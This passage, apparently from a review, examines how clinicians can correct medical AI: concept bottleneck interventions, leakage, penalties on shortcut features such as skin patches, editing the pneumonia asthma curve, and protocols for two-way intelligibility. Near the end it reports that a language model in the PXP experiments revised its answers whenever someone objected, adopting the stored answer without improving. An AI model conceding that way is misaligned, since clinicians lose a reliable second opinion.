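The oracle test shows that better findings lead to better diagnoses on average. Neither test shows that a clinician would notice the errors. Yang and colleagues illustrate one correction, in which changing "skin thickening" moved a prediction from benign to malignant, but a single chosen example can't show how often that happens.

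### Which finding to ask about

Few clinicians have time to check 45 findings per scan, so *Measuring What Matters* (2026), which proposes benchmarks for these models, measures the gain in accuracy from at most b corrections per case. It notes that the gain depends on which cases and findings people are asked to check.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, have the software choose. After each answer it scores the remaining findings and asks about the one with the highest score:

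score = α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

Uncertainty is the entropy of g's prediction, which is highest at a probability of 0.5. Influence is how much the diagnosis is expected to change once the answer is known. Cost is the effort of getting the answer. The developers tune the weights α, β and γ on separate data.

For the knee in the earlier example, before any correction:

| Finding | Probability from g | Risk if absent | Risk if present |
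|---|---|---|---|
| Narrowed joint space | 0.9 | 32% | 78% |
| Bone spur | 0.8 | 28% | 82% |
| Calcium deposits | 0.5 | 69% | 79% |

The model is least certain about the calcium deposits, but confirming or ruling them out would barely change the predicted risk. Asking about the spur is more useful, because there is real doubt about it and the answer could change the risk by dozens of percentage points. The published formula for influence understates this effect because it averages the predictions over the possible answers before comparing that average with the current prediction, so a possible rise and a possible fall partly cancel out. It gives the spur an influence of only 2.5 points, though that is still more than the joint space (0.9) or the calcium (0.3).

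For chest X-rays, the researchers consulted experts and set the cost at 1 for findings that are very easy to label, 3 for moderately difficult ones and 10 for very difficult ones. Anyone can spot a fracture or a support device, while some findings need a radiologist.

Choosing questions case by case worked better than asking them in a fixed order on chest X-rays, knee X-rays and bird photographs. The size of the advantage is unclear, because the paper's abstract gives accuracy gains of 5–10% with five questions and its results section gives 20–25%. Chauhan and colleagues took all the answers from existing annotations and ran no experiments with people.

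For one bird photograph, the software prompted the user for the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were closed. The annotations could supply both answers because they described the species rather than the photograph, but a person looking at the photograph might not have been able to answer. On an X-ray, too, the findings that the model predicts with the least certainty may be the ones that radiologists find hardest to judge.

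### Findings that carry hidden information

Correction gives a clinician control only if the entry marked "bone spur" contains only information about bone spurs. Suppose g learns to output 0.78 for a spur in a mildly arthritic knee and 0.82 for one in a severely arthritic knee. A radiologist would read both numbers as "probably a spur", but f can learn to infer severity from the difference. If she confirms the spur by entering 1, she removes the information about severity, so a correct input can make the diagnosis worse. Researchers call this leakage, and it could explain why Koh's control model got worse under correction.

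*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines the amount of leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the list of findings as yes-or-no values, ĉ is the list of probabilities from g, and H is the uncertainty that remains about the diagnosis y. If the probabilities add no information about the diagnosis beyond the yes-or-no values, the two terms are equal and leakage is zero.

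Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024) report in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* that information leaks even when f receives only the yes-or-no values. For example, a network could mark an odd combination of findings as present to signal a particular diagnosis. Sun, Yuan and colleagues' own model uses a hierarchy of findings and only those most relevant to the predicted diagnosis, which they say reduces leakage significantly.

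A strict bottleneck can reduce accuracy, because named findings rarely cover everything in an image that bears on the diagnosis. Some developers therefore add a side channel that carries further image information directly to f. *Learning a Clinically-Relevant Concept Bottleneck for Lesion Detection in Breast Ultrasound* (Bunnell, 2024) reports that corrections helped less in the version with a side channel, which suggests that its cancer classifier was not using the findings.

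Even without the side channel, correction had mixed results. Under a "minimal" correction strategy the AUC rose from 0.863 to 0.885, but under a "maximal" one it fell to 0.839. Bunnell suggests that the maximal strategy gave the classifier values unlike the probabilities it was trained on.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage can be harmless as long as the information about each finding stays in the part of the model that a correction overwrites. Developers can encourage this by penalizing, during training, any error in the diagnosis that remains after every finding has been corrected.

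*Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) proves that the conditions proposed for harmless leakage don't guarantee that corrections help. In the cases it constructs, one condition holds exactly and the other holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the findings increases the error by an arbitrarily large amount. Experiments are needed to show how common such cases are.

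### One correction among many

Findings tend to occur together. If the model has missed both a narrowed joint space and a bone spur, and the radiologist corrects only the spur, f receives a combination that may have been rare in its training data. The prediction could then be less accurate than if she had corrected nothing.

Verghese and colleagues tested partial correction on bird photographs, using models with 50 findings each and correcting the findings in 512 random orders. They trained the models with the penalty that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends. Correcting all 50 findings reduced the average error slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders, the average error was at some point higher than with no corrections.

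Their remedy is a second penalty, which applies whenever one more correction makes the prediction worse:

penalty = max(0, error after the next correction − error before it)

With both penalties, the share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%. The average worst increase in error fell from 0.0054 to 0.0004, and the models still identified about 78% of the birds correctly. The increases were small even without the penalties, but results from bird photographs can't show how large they would be in radiology. Harm was greater when the named findings left out more of what mattered for the task, which is likely in medicine.

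Verghese and colleagues also cite methods that use a correction to update related findings, so that confirming a spur could raise the probability of a narrowed joint space. This saves the clinician work, but if she is wrong about the spur, her mistake also affects the related findings.

### When the clinician is wrong

Unlike an oracle, radiologists sometimes misread X-rays and disagree with each other. This is one reason why annotations of medical findings are often noisy, according to Harmanani, Long and colleagues (2026) in *Vision-Language Models Encode Clinical Guidelines for Concept-Based Medical Reasoning*.

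Suppose a model is right about a bone spur in 90% of patients and a radiologist in 85%, and that their errors are independent. In 1,000 patients, they will disagree on 220. The model will be right in 135 of those cases and the radiologist in 85. If she overwrites the model's finding every time they disagree, she makes the findings less accurate. She can still improve them if she overwrites a finding only when she is sure, for example because she recognises an artefact, but the oracle experiments don't test whether clinicians can tell when to do that.

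Verghese and colleagues mention one technical approach, in which the model learns which findings to hand over to an expert. This would help only if the model can predict which findings the expert would judge more reliably than it would.

Harmanani and colleagues work around noisy findings by computing the diagnosis directly from the image. The findings go to a separate language model, which writes the explanation. On breast ultrasound, this design reached an AUC of 94.2%, compared with 92.0% for a version that computed the diagnosis from the findings. However, a radiologist can no longer correct the diagnosis by removing a finding, because doing so could change the written explanation but not the predicted diagnosis.

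None of these experiments on medical images had practising clinicians correct findings live and then measured the resulting diagnoses. The best evidence on human corrections comes from *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, 2026), which reports two studies with 705 participants in total. The participants are not described as clinicians, and each study used a different task with two possible answers. Being able to change the model's findings could make people more accurate than they were alone or with an AI system that gave no explanation, but only when they found the task difficult, could easily identify the findings and actively interacted with the model.

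Findings need to be easy to identify, but software that asks about the most uncertain ones will tend to ask about those that are hardest to see. Bogani also warns that inaccurate findings may undermine people's trust in the model, although people would have nothing to correct if the findings were always accurate.

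## Changing a model by correcting its reasons

After a radiologist removes a false bone spur from one patient's findings, the model can still make the same mistake on the next X-ray. To prevent that, developers have to change the model, and they can learn what to change from a clinician's objection to its reasons. In explanatory interactive learning, the software shows an expert a prediction and the reason for it, and the expert marks any part of the reason that is wrong. The developers then retrain the model with a penalty for relying on that part, and the expert checks the model again.

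Models usually learn from labels, which give the right answer but not the reasons for it. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this limit with a program that sorts email. A user can relabel a colleague's message about baseball as personal, but can't control which words the program will use to sort the next one. Labels help even less when the program gives the right answer for the wrong reason, because the label is already correct.

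### A penalty on the wrong reason

Developers train a neural network by adjusting its weights to make a number called the loss as small as possible. Normally the loss measures how wrong the predictions are. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, added a term for wrong reasons:

loss = −Σₙ Σₖ yₙₖ log ŷₙₖ + λ₁ Σₙ Σⱼ (Aₙⱼ · ∂/∂xₙⱼ Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

The formula starts with the usual prediction error. For image n, yₙₖ is 1 if k is the correct diagnosis and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the probability the model assigns to k. The error is small when the model assigns a high probability to the correct diagnosis.

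The middle term penalises wrong reasons. Here xₙⱼ is pixel j of image n, and Aₙⱼ is 1 if the expert marked that pixel as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative, or gradient, measures how much the model's log probabilities would change if the pixel changed slightly. Squaring it penalises changes in either direction, and unmarked pixels add nothing to the penalty. The last term is standard and keeps the weights θ small. The developers choose λ₁ and λ₂, which set the strength of the two penalties.

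Suppose a model that adds up log-odds of skin cancer gets a photograph of a harmless mole with a coloured patch beside it, and an expert marks the patch as irrelevant. Treat the patch as one input with weight w. With two possible diagnoses, the gradient for the patch works out at w × (1 − 2 × risk). Setting λ₁ to 1 and ignoring the λ₂ term gives:

| What the prediction relies on | Predicted risk | Prediction error | Penalty | Total |
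|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patch, with weight −3 | 5% | 0.05 | 7.37 | 7.42 |
| The patch, with weight −1 | 27% | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.53 |
| Nothing | 50% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| The mole itself, which contributes −3 | 5% | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

Without the penalty, the patch would be as good a basis for the prediction as the mole. The penalty makes the training loss highest when the network relies heavily on the patch and lowest when it learns from the mole. However, relying on the patch a little still gives a lower loss than using neither, so part of the shortcut may remain if the network can't learn enough from the mole. Ross and colleagues chose a soft penalty because an expert's markings may be imprecise.

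Developers often choose settings such as λ₁ by trying several values and keeping the one that gives the best accuracy on set-aside images. That doesn't work if those images contain the same patches, because a model that uses the shortcut will score well on them. Ross and colleagues instead recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty and the prediction error are about the same size.

The researchers tested the method on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images the shade of the square depended on the digit, and in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% of the training images right but only 55% of the test images. After the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, the network scored about 96%, as well as one trained on digits without squares.

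Sometimes nobody can say in advance which of a model's reasons is wrong. For such cases, Ross and colleagues trained a series of models, penalizing each one for relying on the same reasons as the earlier ones, so that an expert could pick the model whose reasons make sense. They did not have experts make this choice.

### Coloured patches beside harmless moles

The patch example comes from a real collection of skin photographs, in which about half of the benign images and none of the cancerous ones contain a coloured patch. Rieger, Singh and colleagues (2019) used 21,654 of these images, 19,372 of them benign, in *Interpretations are Useful*. A network could therefore classify well over 9,000 benign images correctly from the patch alone.

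Testing the network on more images from the same collection won't expose the fault, because all the patches in the collection are beside benign lesions. The network could miss a melanoma with a patch next to it, but the collection has no such image. An expert can find the fault from a heat map, which colours each part of a photograph by how much it influenced the prediction. If the map highlights the patch and not the lesion, a dermatologist knows that the network's answer of "benign" was right for the wrong reason.

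Rieger and colleagues used a rule to find the patches instead of asking dermatologists to mark them. The rule picked out regions whose colour differed substantially from "typical caucasian skin tone", so it would need rethinking for patients with darker skin. Their penalty replaces the gradient used in *Right for the Right Reasons* with an importance score for the whole patch. The software calculates this score as it makes the prediction, and training pushes it towards zero.

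| Training method | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary training, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| Gradient penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Importance penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The importance penalty worked best, but leaving out the patch images worked nearly as well. The gradient penalty made the model much worse, although memory limits kept Rieger and colleagues from trying many settings for it.

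The drop from 0.93 to 0.87 probably occurred because the images with patches were easier to classify, not because the model relied on patches. The model that never saw a patch in training dropped by almost as much. None of these figures measures how well a model classifies a melanoma with a patch beside it.

### A cleaner heat map can hide the same mistake

To test how well networks classify skin photographs when a sticking plaster is misleading, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023), in *Reveal to Revise*, cut plasters out of some photographs and pasted them onto others. For one network, VGG-16, the gradient penalty reduced the share of the heat map that fell on the plaster from 45.5% to 14.3%. Accuracy on the altered images rose from 71.5% to 74.4%, while accuracy on the original test images fell from 80.1% to 78.0%.

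They also planted a fault of their own by adding a piece of text to 10% of the melanoma images used for training. Then they put the text on every test image:

| Network | Correction | Share of heat map on the text | Accuracy with text on every image |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | None | 76.3% | 19.1% |
| VGG-16 | Gradient penalty | 12.0% | 32.4% |
| ResNet-18 | None | 37.6% | 35.6% |
| ResNet-18 | Gradient penalty | 16.9% | 75.7% |
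| EfficientNet-B0 | None | 63.9% | 30.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Added text signal | 65.6% | 79.4% |

After correction, VGG-16's heat map looks repaired, but the text still misleads the network on most images. Pahde and colleagues suggest that the signal from the text was too strong to unlearn by retraining only the last layers. EfficientNet-B0 recovered its accuracy after correction, but its heat map still falls mostly on the text. Its correction added the internal signal for the text to every training image, so that the signal no longer indicated melanoma.

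An expert who approves a correction because the heat map has improved may therefore be approving a model that still has the fault. The remedy is to put the misleading feature where it doesn't belong and test how the model behaves, as Pahde and colleagues did, but this only works for features that somebody has already found.

Some shortcuts that models learn are hard to find. On hand X-rays used to estimate a child's bone age, radiologists place a lead "L" to show which side is which. The dataset scales all hands to a similar size, so the "L" looks bigger beside a small child's hand, and a network can estimate age from the letter's size. One of the two search methods that Pahde and colleagues used found this shortcut and the other missed it. They prefer automated searches because having a person examine explanations one prediction at a time is slow.

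People may also see the fault and fail to act on it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling software that recognises dog breeds. The participants saw photographs, predictions and heat maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each model for sale. When a model relied on the background, most noticed that the heat map did not highlight what they expected. Even so, with one of the three explanation methods, the median rating was 3 for both this model and a sound one. With each of the other two methods, the median was 2 for this model and 4 for the sound one. Radiologists might do better with X-rays, but the study gives no reason to assume that they would.

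### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

A coloured patch has nothing to do with cancer, so any expert would want the model to ignore it. A pattern that is medically real is harder to deal with. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest at home. One of the project's programs learned readable rules, including one that linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

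Caruana, Lou and colleagues explain in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* why pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than pneumonia patients in general. Those with asthma usually went straight to intensive care, and the treatment there was very effective.

Suppose 20% of asthmatic pneumonia patients would die if they stayed at home, 5% die with intensive care, and 11% of all pneumonia patients die. The records for asthmatic patients show only the 5% rate, which correctly predicts their risk under the usual care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit an asthmatic patient needs to know the 20% risk. A doctor who relied on the model's 5%, which is below the 11% average, would send the patient home. In his 2022 talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana said such a model was good for health insurers but needed repair before anyone used it for treatment decisions.

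Photographs from another clinic might reveal that a model relies on the patches, but records from another hospital would probably show the same asthma pattern, because doctors there also treat asthmatic patients quickly. Relying on the asthma pattern makes a model more accurate on test patients, too.

The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The team rejected the networks because, although it knew several ways to fix the asthma problem, it could not see what else they had learned. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to records of 14,199 of the patients and found that chest pain and chronic lung disease also appeared to lower the risk. They suspect these patterns have the same cause as the asthma pattern. According to AAAS's *Intelligible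 Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers believe that the old networks had also learned the chest-pain pattern without anyone knowing.

### Redrawing a curve by hand

The readable model was a generalized additive model, which works like the sepsis model but can use a curve in place of a fixed number of points:

log-odds = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

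Each input has a curve that shows how much each value of that input adds to the predicted log-odds. The version that Caruana and colleagues used also has terms for some pairs of inputs. An expert can correct a curve by changing its shape, without marking images or retraining the model. Caruana and colleagues propose correcting the asthma effect by setting the asthma term to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk.

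*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits on screen. Users select part of a curve and flatten, smooth or delete it, or make it rise steadily. Two physicians on the research team used it with their colleagues on two medical models. In the pneumonia model, the group deleted the asthma effect. They also raised the predicted risk for patients over 100, which had been about the same as for people 30 years younger. This edit affected 28 patients, disproportionately women, in a sample of 5,000 and created two new false alarms. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.0004, so even a serious mistake about a small group would barely change it.

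The sepsis model, fitted to data from 26,564 children, had a small dip in predicted risk between 103 and 104°F. The physician suspected that the dip came from doctors waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down, and feared that it would make sick children look healthier than they were. The physician flattened it, saying that "taking out unpredictable behaviors from a model to my mind is deeply safer".

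But an unexpected shape can also carry real information. In the same model, the risk stayed level across a range of moderately fast breathing rates. Replacing that level stretch with a straight rising line would have raised the predicted risk for many children with asthma or bronchiolitis, a common lung infection, who breathe fast but are unlikely to need treatment for sepsis. The group noticed this, so they used a tool that made only the smallest changes needed to stop the curve from falling.

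GAM Changer shows how each edit affects accuracy for the patients concerned, records the edit with a date and a note, and lets users undo it. These features help people find and reverse mistakes, but they don't show whether an edit was a mistake. Deleting a true signal and deleting the asthma effect may both lower accuracy on past patients. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out why the pattern exists, for example by checking how doctors treated those patients.

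The formal user study included seven data scientists and no physicians, and its model predicted whether people would repay loans. Five of the seven thought one odd-looking part of a curve made sense, but two of those five removed it anyway. One of those two worried about careless use of the tool: "Anyone behind the model can just add whatever relationship they want." Wang and colleagues planned to adapt the sepsis model for a large hospital and study it there, but their paper has no results from patient care.

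### Adding findings to an existing image model

For image networks, which have no curves to redraw, Thapa, Quest and colleagues (2026) build a concept bottleneck model onto an existing network in *Beyond Explanation*. They leave the network unchanged and translate its internal numbers into those of BioMedCLIP, a model that links medical images with text. They can then score each image for findings such as fluid in the abdomen, and a new final layer derives the diagnosis from these scores.

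When the model's diagnosis is wrong, a search program ranks the findings by their influence on the correct diagnosis. It tries setting the top finding to present or absent, then tries every combination of the top two, and so on until the model gives the correct diagnosis. Each altered list of findings, paired with the correct diagnosis, becomes an extra training example for the final layer.

The program has the correct diagnosis but doesn't check the findings against the image. If a scan shows fluid, and deleting fluid from the list of findings produces the correct diagnosis, the final layer learns from a list that is false for that patient. The search shows which findings the final layer depends on but not which ones it should depend on, although the paper presents it as separating causal findings from spurious ones.

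Clinicians took part, but the paper doesn't measure what they contributed. Experts helped settle the list of 34 findings for ovarian ultrasound and evaluated predictions and interventions on a separate group of scans. Thapa and colleagues don't give the number of experts, their ratings or how often they disagreed with the program. In the published algorithm, the program chooses the interventions, although Thapa and colleagues call them expert-guided.

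The improvements were small. On one set of ultrasound scans, retuning the final layer left accuracy at 85.0%, below the original model's 89.0%. On a harder set, accuracy rose from 74.0% to 75.3%, and on chest X-rays from 57% to 59%. The paper reports no test of whether chance could explain these gains.

### Corrections to a model already in use

Once a hospital or regulator has tested a model, any of these corrections produces a different model, and the old test results no longer strictly apply. Teso and colleagues' principles for correctable software include making changes easy to reverse and always acting on feedback, because people who feel ignored may stop giving it. But if a hospital's software applies every correction immediately, one tired doctor's mistake can affect every later patient.

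In *From Few-Shot Segmentation to Clinician-in-the-Loop Medical Image Analysis*, Zhu (2026) proposes a framework for software that outlines organs and lesions in scans. Zhu calls updating a model from a single, possibly wrong correction a "structural hazard", and argues that being able to reverse an update matters more than making it quickly. The proposed system would keep a correction for use on later cases only if different readers reproduced it. The paper presents no data from clinicians.

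A hospital could apply a doctor's correction to the current patient immediately and send it to the developers, who would combine it with others and retest the model before releasing a new version. Retesting protects later patients from a hasty edit, but the fault remains until the next release, so the doctor who reported it has to keep overriding the same wrong prediction.

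## Rules for a two-way exchange between clinician and model

When developers retrain a model on a clinician's objections, they usually assume that the clinician is right. *A Model for Intelligible Interaction Between Agents That Predict and Explain* (Baskar, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2023) proposes a protocol, called PXP, in which either party can correct the other. One party sends a prediction about a case and an explanation. The other compares both with its own and ratifies, refutes, revises or rejects. Each reply also includes the sender's current prediction and explanation. The sequence of replies is meant to show an observer whether each party found the other's messages intelligible.

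Each party, human or machine, needs five functions:

| Function | What it does |
|---|---|
| PREDICT | Gives the party's prediction for a case |
| EXPLAIN | Gives the party's reasons for that prediction |
| LEARN | Updates the party's general view of such cases after a message |
| MATCH | Decides whether two predictions are the same, or close enough |
| AGREE | Decides whether two explanations agree |

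Software performs PREDICT by running the model, and a radiologist does it by reading the X-ray. MATCH is easy when the predictions are labels such as "Covid" and "not Covid", but AGREE is harder. A program can compare two explanations written in formal logic, whereas Baskar and colleagues expect that comparing explanations in ordinary language may require another model fitted to data. Their main results also assume that the two parties apply MATCH and AGREE in the same way. Those results no longer hold if, for example, a radiologist treats "hazy patch" and "ground-glass opacity" as the same and the software treats them as different.

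### How agreement selects the reply

| | Explanations agree | Explanations disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Predictions match** | Ratify | Refute or revise |
| **Predictions differ** | Refute or revise | Reject |

If the parties initially agree on only the prediction or only the explanation, the receiver runs LEARN on the message and makes a new prediction and explanation. It replies "revise" if both now agree with the sender's, and "refute" otherwise. If the parties initially disagree on both, the receiver rejects the message without trying to learn from it.

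A session could continue forever if the two parties kept refuting each other. A version called PXP(k) allows each kind of repetition at most k times, and Baskar and colleagues prove that every PXP(k) session ends if both parties have the same MATCH and AGREE.

A session is one-way intelligible for a party if that party ratifies or revises at least once and never rejects. It is two-way intelligible if this is true of both parties. Suppose the software makes a prediction, the doctor refutes the explanation, the software revises and the doctor then ratifies. This session is two-way intelligible because each party has revised or ratified and neither has rejected anything.

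### Seventeen of thirty X-rays

Baskar and colleagues apply these definitions to an earlier study by Khincha, Krishnan and colleagues (2020), *Constructing and Evaluating an Explainable Model for COVID-19 Diagnosis from Chest X-rays*. The software worked like a concept bottleneck model with a decision tree as its second stage, and the tree's path through the findings became the written explanation. The tree was 97.3% accurate, compared with 98.5% for a network that predicted the diagnosis directly from the image.

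The software classified one X-ray as "not Covid". Its explanation listed five reasons: a high probability of an enlarged heart, and low probabilities of air-space opacification (a whitish area where something other than air fills the lung), emphysema, a collapsed lung and fibrosis. A senior radiologist objected that the explanation omitted an opacity in the right upper lobe, which was consistent with Covid.

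The explanation did mention opacification, but only as improbable, so the disagreement was about what the image showed. If the model had accepted corrections, the radiologist could have changed that finding and had the tree recompute the diagnosis. But the software could not receive a reply, so the exchange ended with the objection.

The radiologist assessed 30 images in this way:

| Radiologist's view of the explanation | Prediction correct | Prediction wrong | Unsure | Reply assigned by Baskar and colleagues |
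|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | 17 | 0 | 0 | 17 ratified |
| Incomplete | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 refuted |
| Incorrect | 3 | 2 | 3 | 6 refuted, 2 rejected |

The radiologist ratified 17 explanations, refuted 11 and rejected 2. These labels are an interpretation, since the radiologist gave ordinary written feedback and Baskar and colleagues later translated it into these categories. They also did not strictly follow their own reply table. In three cases the radiologist thought the prediction wrong and the explanation incomplete, which looks like disagreement on both, but Baskar and colleagues counted these as refuted. Counting them as rejected would not change the number ratified.

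By the protocol's definition, only the 17 ratified cases are intelligible to the radiologist. The count rises to 28 of the 30 explanations under the six axioms the paper starts from, three for each direction. Under these axioms, an explanation is intelligible to its recipient if the recipient ratifies it, refutes it or performs better because of it. Refuting counts because someone who can say what is wrong with an explanation has presumably understood it.

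Baskar and colleagues left refutation out of the definition because the label alone is ambiguous. Someone might refute a mathematical proof because they found a faulty step or because they couldn't follow it, and the label would be "refute" in both cases. The radiologist who named the right upper lobe had clearly understood the explanation, but we know that from the wording of the objection, not from the label. The figure of 17 is therefore conservative in excluding refutations, but it includes ratifications, which are just as ambiguous. A tired radiologist might accept an explanation without following it, and it would still count as intelligible under the protocol.

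### A pathologist who wrote 750 rules

Unlike the Covid software, PEIRS, a much older program described in 1993, could respond to an objection. It interpreted laboratory results for a chemical pathologist and showed the rules behind each interpretation. The pathologist either accepted them or entered a correction. After a correction, PEIRS had to add or change a rule so that it agreed with the pathologist. In PXP's terms, the pathologist refuted, the program revised and the pathologist ratified, which makes the session two-way intelligible.

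Baskar and colleagues recount that PEIRS began with about 200 rules and had 950 after about 120 working days. One pathologist, who had no programming experience, made all the changes. The program interpreted around 500 reports a day, and in about 92% of cases both its conclusion and its reasons were right. A commercial successor was still interpreting about 8,000 reports a day in 2022.

This is better evidence than the TEIRESIAS session because the pathologist was correcting real errors during routine work, whereas the TEIRESIAS expert repaired a fault that Davis had planted. But PEIRS could not refute the pathologist, so it accepted every correction and turned even mistaken ones into rules. A program can therefore meet the definition of two-way intelligibility without ever challenging the clinician's view.

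### Language models under the protocol

Mestha, Sathyanarayana and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Turn Human–LLM Interaction Through the Lens of a Two-Way Intelligibility Protocol*, ran PXP with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as the machine. The model diagnosed 20 X-rays, each showing one of five conditions such as pneumonia, and proposed ways of synthesising 20 drug molecules. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), a survey of communication protocols for AI agents, the two sides communicated only through a shared database, and a scheduler called on each in turn to write its message there. Each session could last up to ten messages.

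No radiologists were available for the X-ray experiment, so a database of diagnoses and reports written by human experts stood in for the human. The software checked whether the diagnoses matched, and a second language model judged whether the reports were consistent. The database's answers always counted as correct. For the controlled drug experiment, the paper says in one place that a database filled the human's role and in another that one of its authors, a chemist, assessed the answers. Two chemists also did 20 sessions each without the experimental controls.

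| Number of sessions out of 20 | X-rays (median of five runs) | Drugs, controlled | Drugs, chemist 1 | Drugs, chemist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligible for the human side | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Intelligible for the machine | 20 | 20 | 20 | 19 |
| Two-way intelligible | 19 | 18 | 19 | 17 |
| Human side ratified every time | 4 | 8 | 12 | 7 |

The last row helps interpret the high figures above it. The database accepted the language model's first answer for only about 4 of the 20 X-rays, but in 19 sessions it had ratified an answer by the end. Each refutation included the database's own diagnosis and report, so the language model could reach agreement by adopting the answer it had just received. "Intelligible for the human" therefore means here that the machine's answer eventually agreed with a stored one, which doesn't require any human to have understood it.

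Mestha and colleagues also made the rules more lenient. Neither side could reject until the session had reached a set length. Their algorithm counts any change to a party's own answer as a revision, even if the new answer still disagrees with the other side's, so the results cannot be compared with the 17 out of 30 for the Covid software.

In the controlled experiments, the language model revised a prediction only if doing so improved its accuracy on a separate set of cases, and its performance on test data rose as sessions got longer. The sessions with the two chemists had no such check. The model still revised its answers, which counted towards intelligibility, but its performance did not improve accordingly. This is what one would expect if the model changes its answer whenever someone objects, though Mestha and colleagues call it paradoxical.

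The less expert chemist had 19 intelligible sessions, and the other had 17. Mestha and colleagues attribute this difference to chance, because the language model can propose very different syntheses for the same molecule. The experiments also can't show whether such an exchange would help a radiologist make better diagnoses, because the database's answers never changed.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

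Suppose the software reports "not Covid, because air-space opacification is improbable", and the radiologist also misses the opacity. The radiologist ratifies the message, the software ratifies the reply, and the session counts as two-way intelligible. A laboratory test finds the virus the next day, but the replies are the same as if both had been right.

Such errors could be common. If radiologists tend to overlook faint opacities and developers train the software on their readings, it may learn to overlook them too. PXP would then record agreement on the patients who most needed a second opinion.

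As a safeguard, Baskar and colleagues allow for an "oracle", a source whose predictions are assumed to be always correct. It can represent the result of a real-world experiment, such as a perfectly reliable laboratory test in the Covid example. They prove that if one party already has the oracle's answer for a case and the session ends in consensus, both parties will have the correct prediction. However, the protocol doesn't require anyone to consult the oracle, and the proof doesn't apply if neither party does.

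The proof also requires that if prediction A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C. This fails if MATCH accepts numbers that are only close. For example, if risks within five percentage points match, 30% matches 34% and 34% matches 38%, but 30% doesn't match 38%.

An exchange can also make a diagnosis worse. Suppose the radiologist correctly suspects Covid, but the software's explanation persuades her that the opacity is harmless. She changes her diagnosis, and PXP records a revision, which counts towards intelligibility. When Baskar and colleagues prove that their definition fits the axioms, they assume that a party's performance improves whenever it comes to agree with the other's prediction and explanation. That assumption would count the radiologist's change to a wrong diagnosis as an improvement.

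### A case conference with fixed moves

In PXP, comparing predictions and explanations determines the reply, whereas a dialogue game lets each participant choose among permitted moves. Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025), in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations*, designed one for groups of medical experts, who could be people or software. They modelled it on case conferences, where specialists discuss how to diagnose and treat a cancer patient. They spoke informally with a gynaecologist, a radiologist, a general physician and a dentist, then drew 14 requirements from 14 medical papers, including equal participation, a way to resolve disagreements, and some protection against the effects of hierarchy and shyness.

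The first speaker presents the patient's history, a diagnosis, recommendations and any concerns. The others can add information, agree or ask one of three kinds of question. They ask for an explanation if they accept a claim but don't see why it is true, for a justification if they doubt the claim, and for a clarification if they don't understand a term. Anyone who is asked a question must answer it before making any other move. Nobody can simply say "I disagree". This rule is meant to prevent deadlock by making people say what they object to.

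The discussion ends when everyone consents, and any statement that nobody has challenged then counts as agreed. In an example invented by Shaheen and colleagues, a psychologist recommends three thyroid tests and an endocrinologist considers one of them, T3, unnecessary. When the endocrinologist asks the psychologist why he wants it, the software removes T3 from the list of agreed recommendations. In a version with looser rules, she states her objection without asking a question, and T3 stays on the list. The researchers use this comparison to argue for requiring participants to ask questions.

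Shaheen and colleagues assume that participants in the game are assertive, and acknowledge that an unassertive one may end up committed to something she doesn't believe. This is a problem for a game intended to help people who hesitate to contradict a senior colleague. A list of possible questions may encourage a junior doctor to ask one, but if she still says nothing, her silence will be recorded as agreement.

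Six final-year medical students in Barcelona tried the game in two groups of three, using a chat program that enforced the rules. They discussed a patient with a thyroid disorder and were interviewed afterwards. They thought the game could help specialists communicate, though half said they would never ask a colleague for a "justification" because it sounded aggressive. Three wanted a way to agree only partly. No conflicts arose, so the study could not test how well the game resolves them. No software took part as an expert.

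### Justification or understanding

Shaheen and colleagues distinguish between asking for an explanation and asking for a justification, which raises the question of which one a doctor wants from diagnostic software. In argumentation theory, which studies how people give and challenge reasons, Douglas Walton models an explanatory dialogue as one party passing its understanding to the other. Bodlović, Lewiński and colleagues (2024) argue in *Explanatory Dialogues and Digital Medicine* that this is usually a poor description of what a doctor wants.

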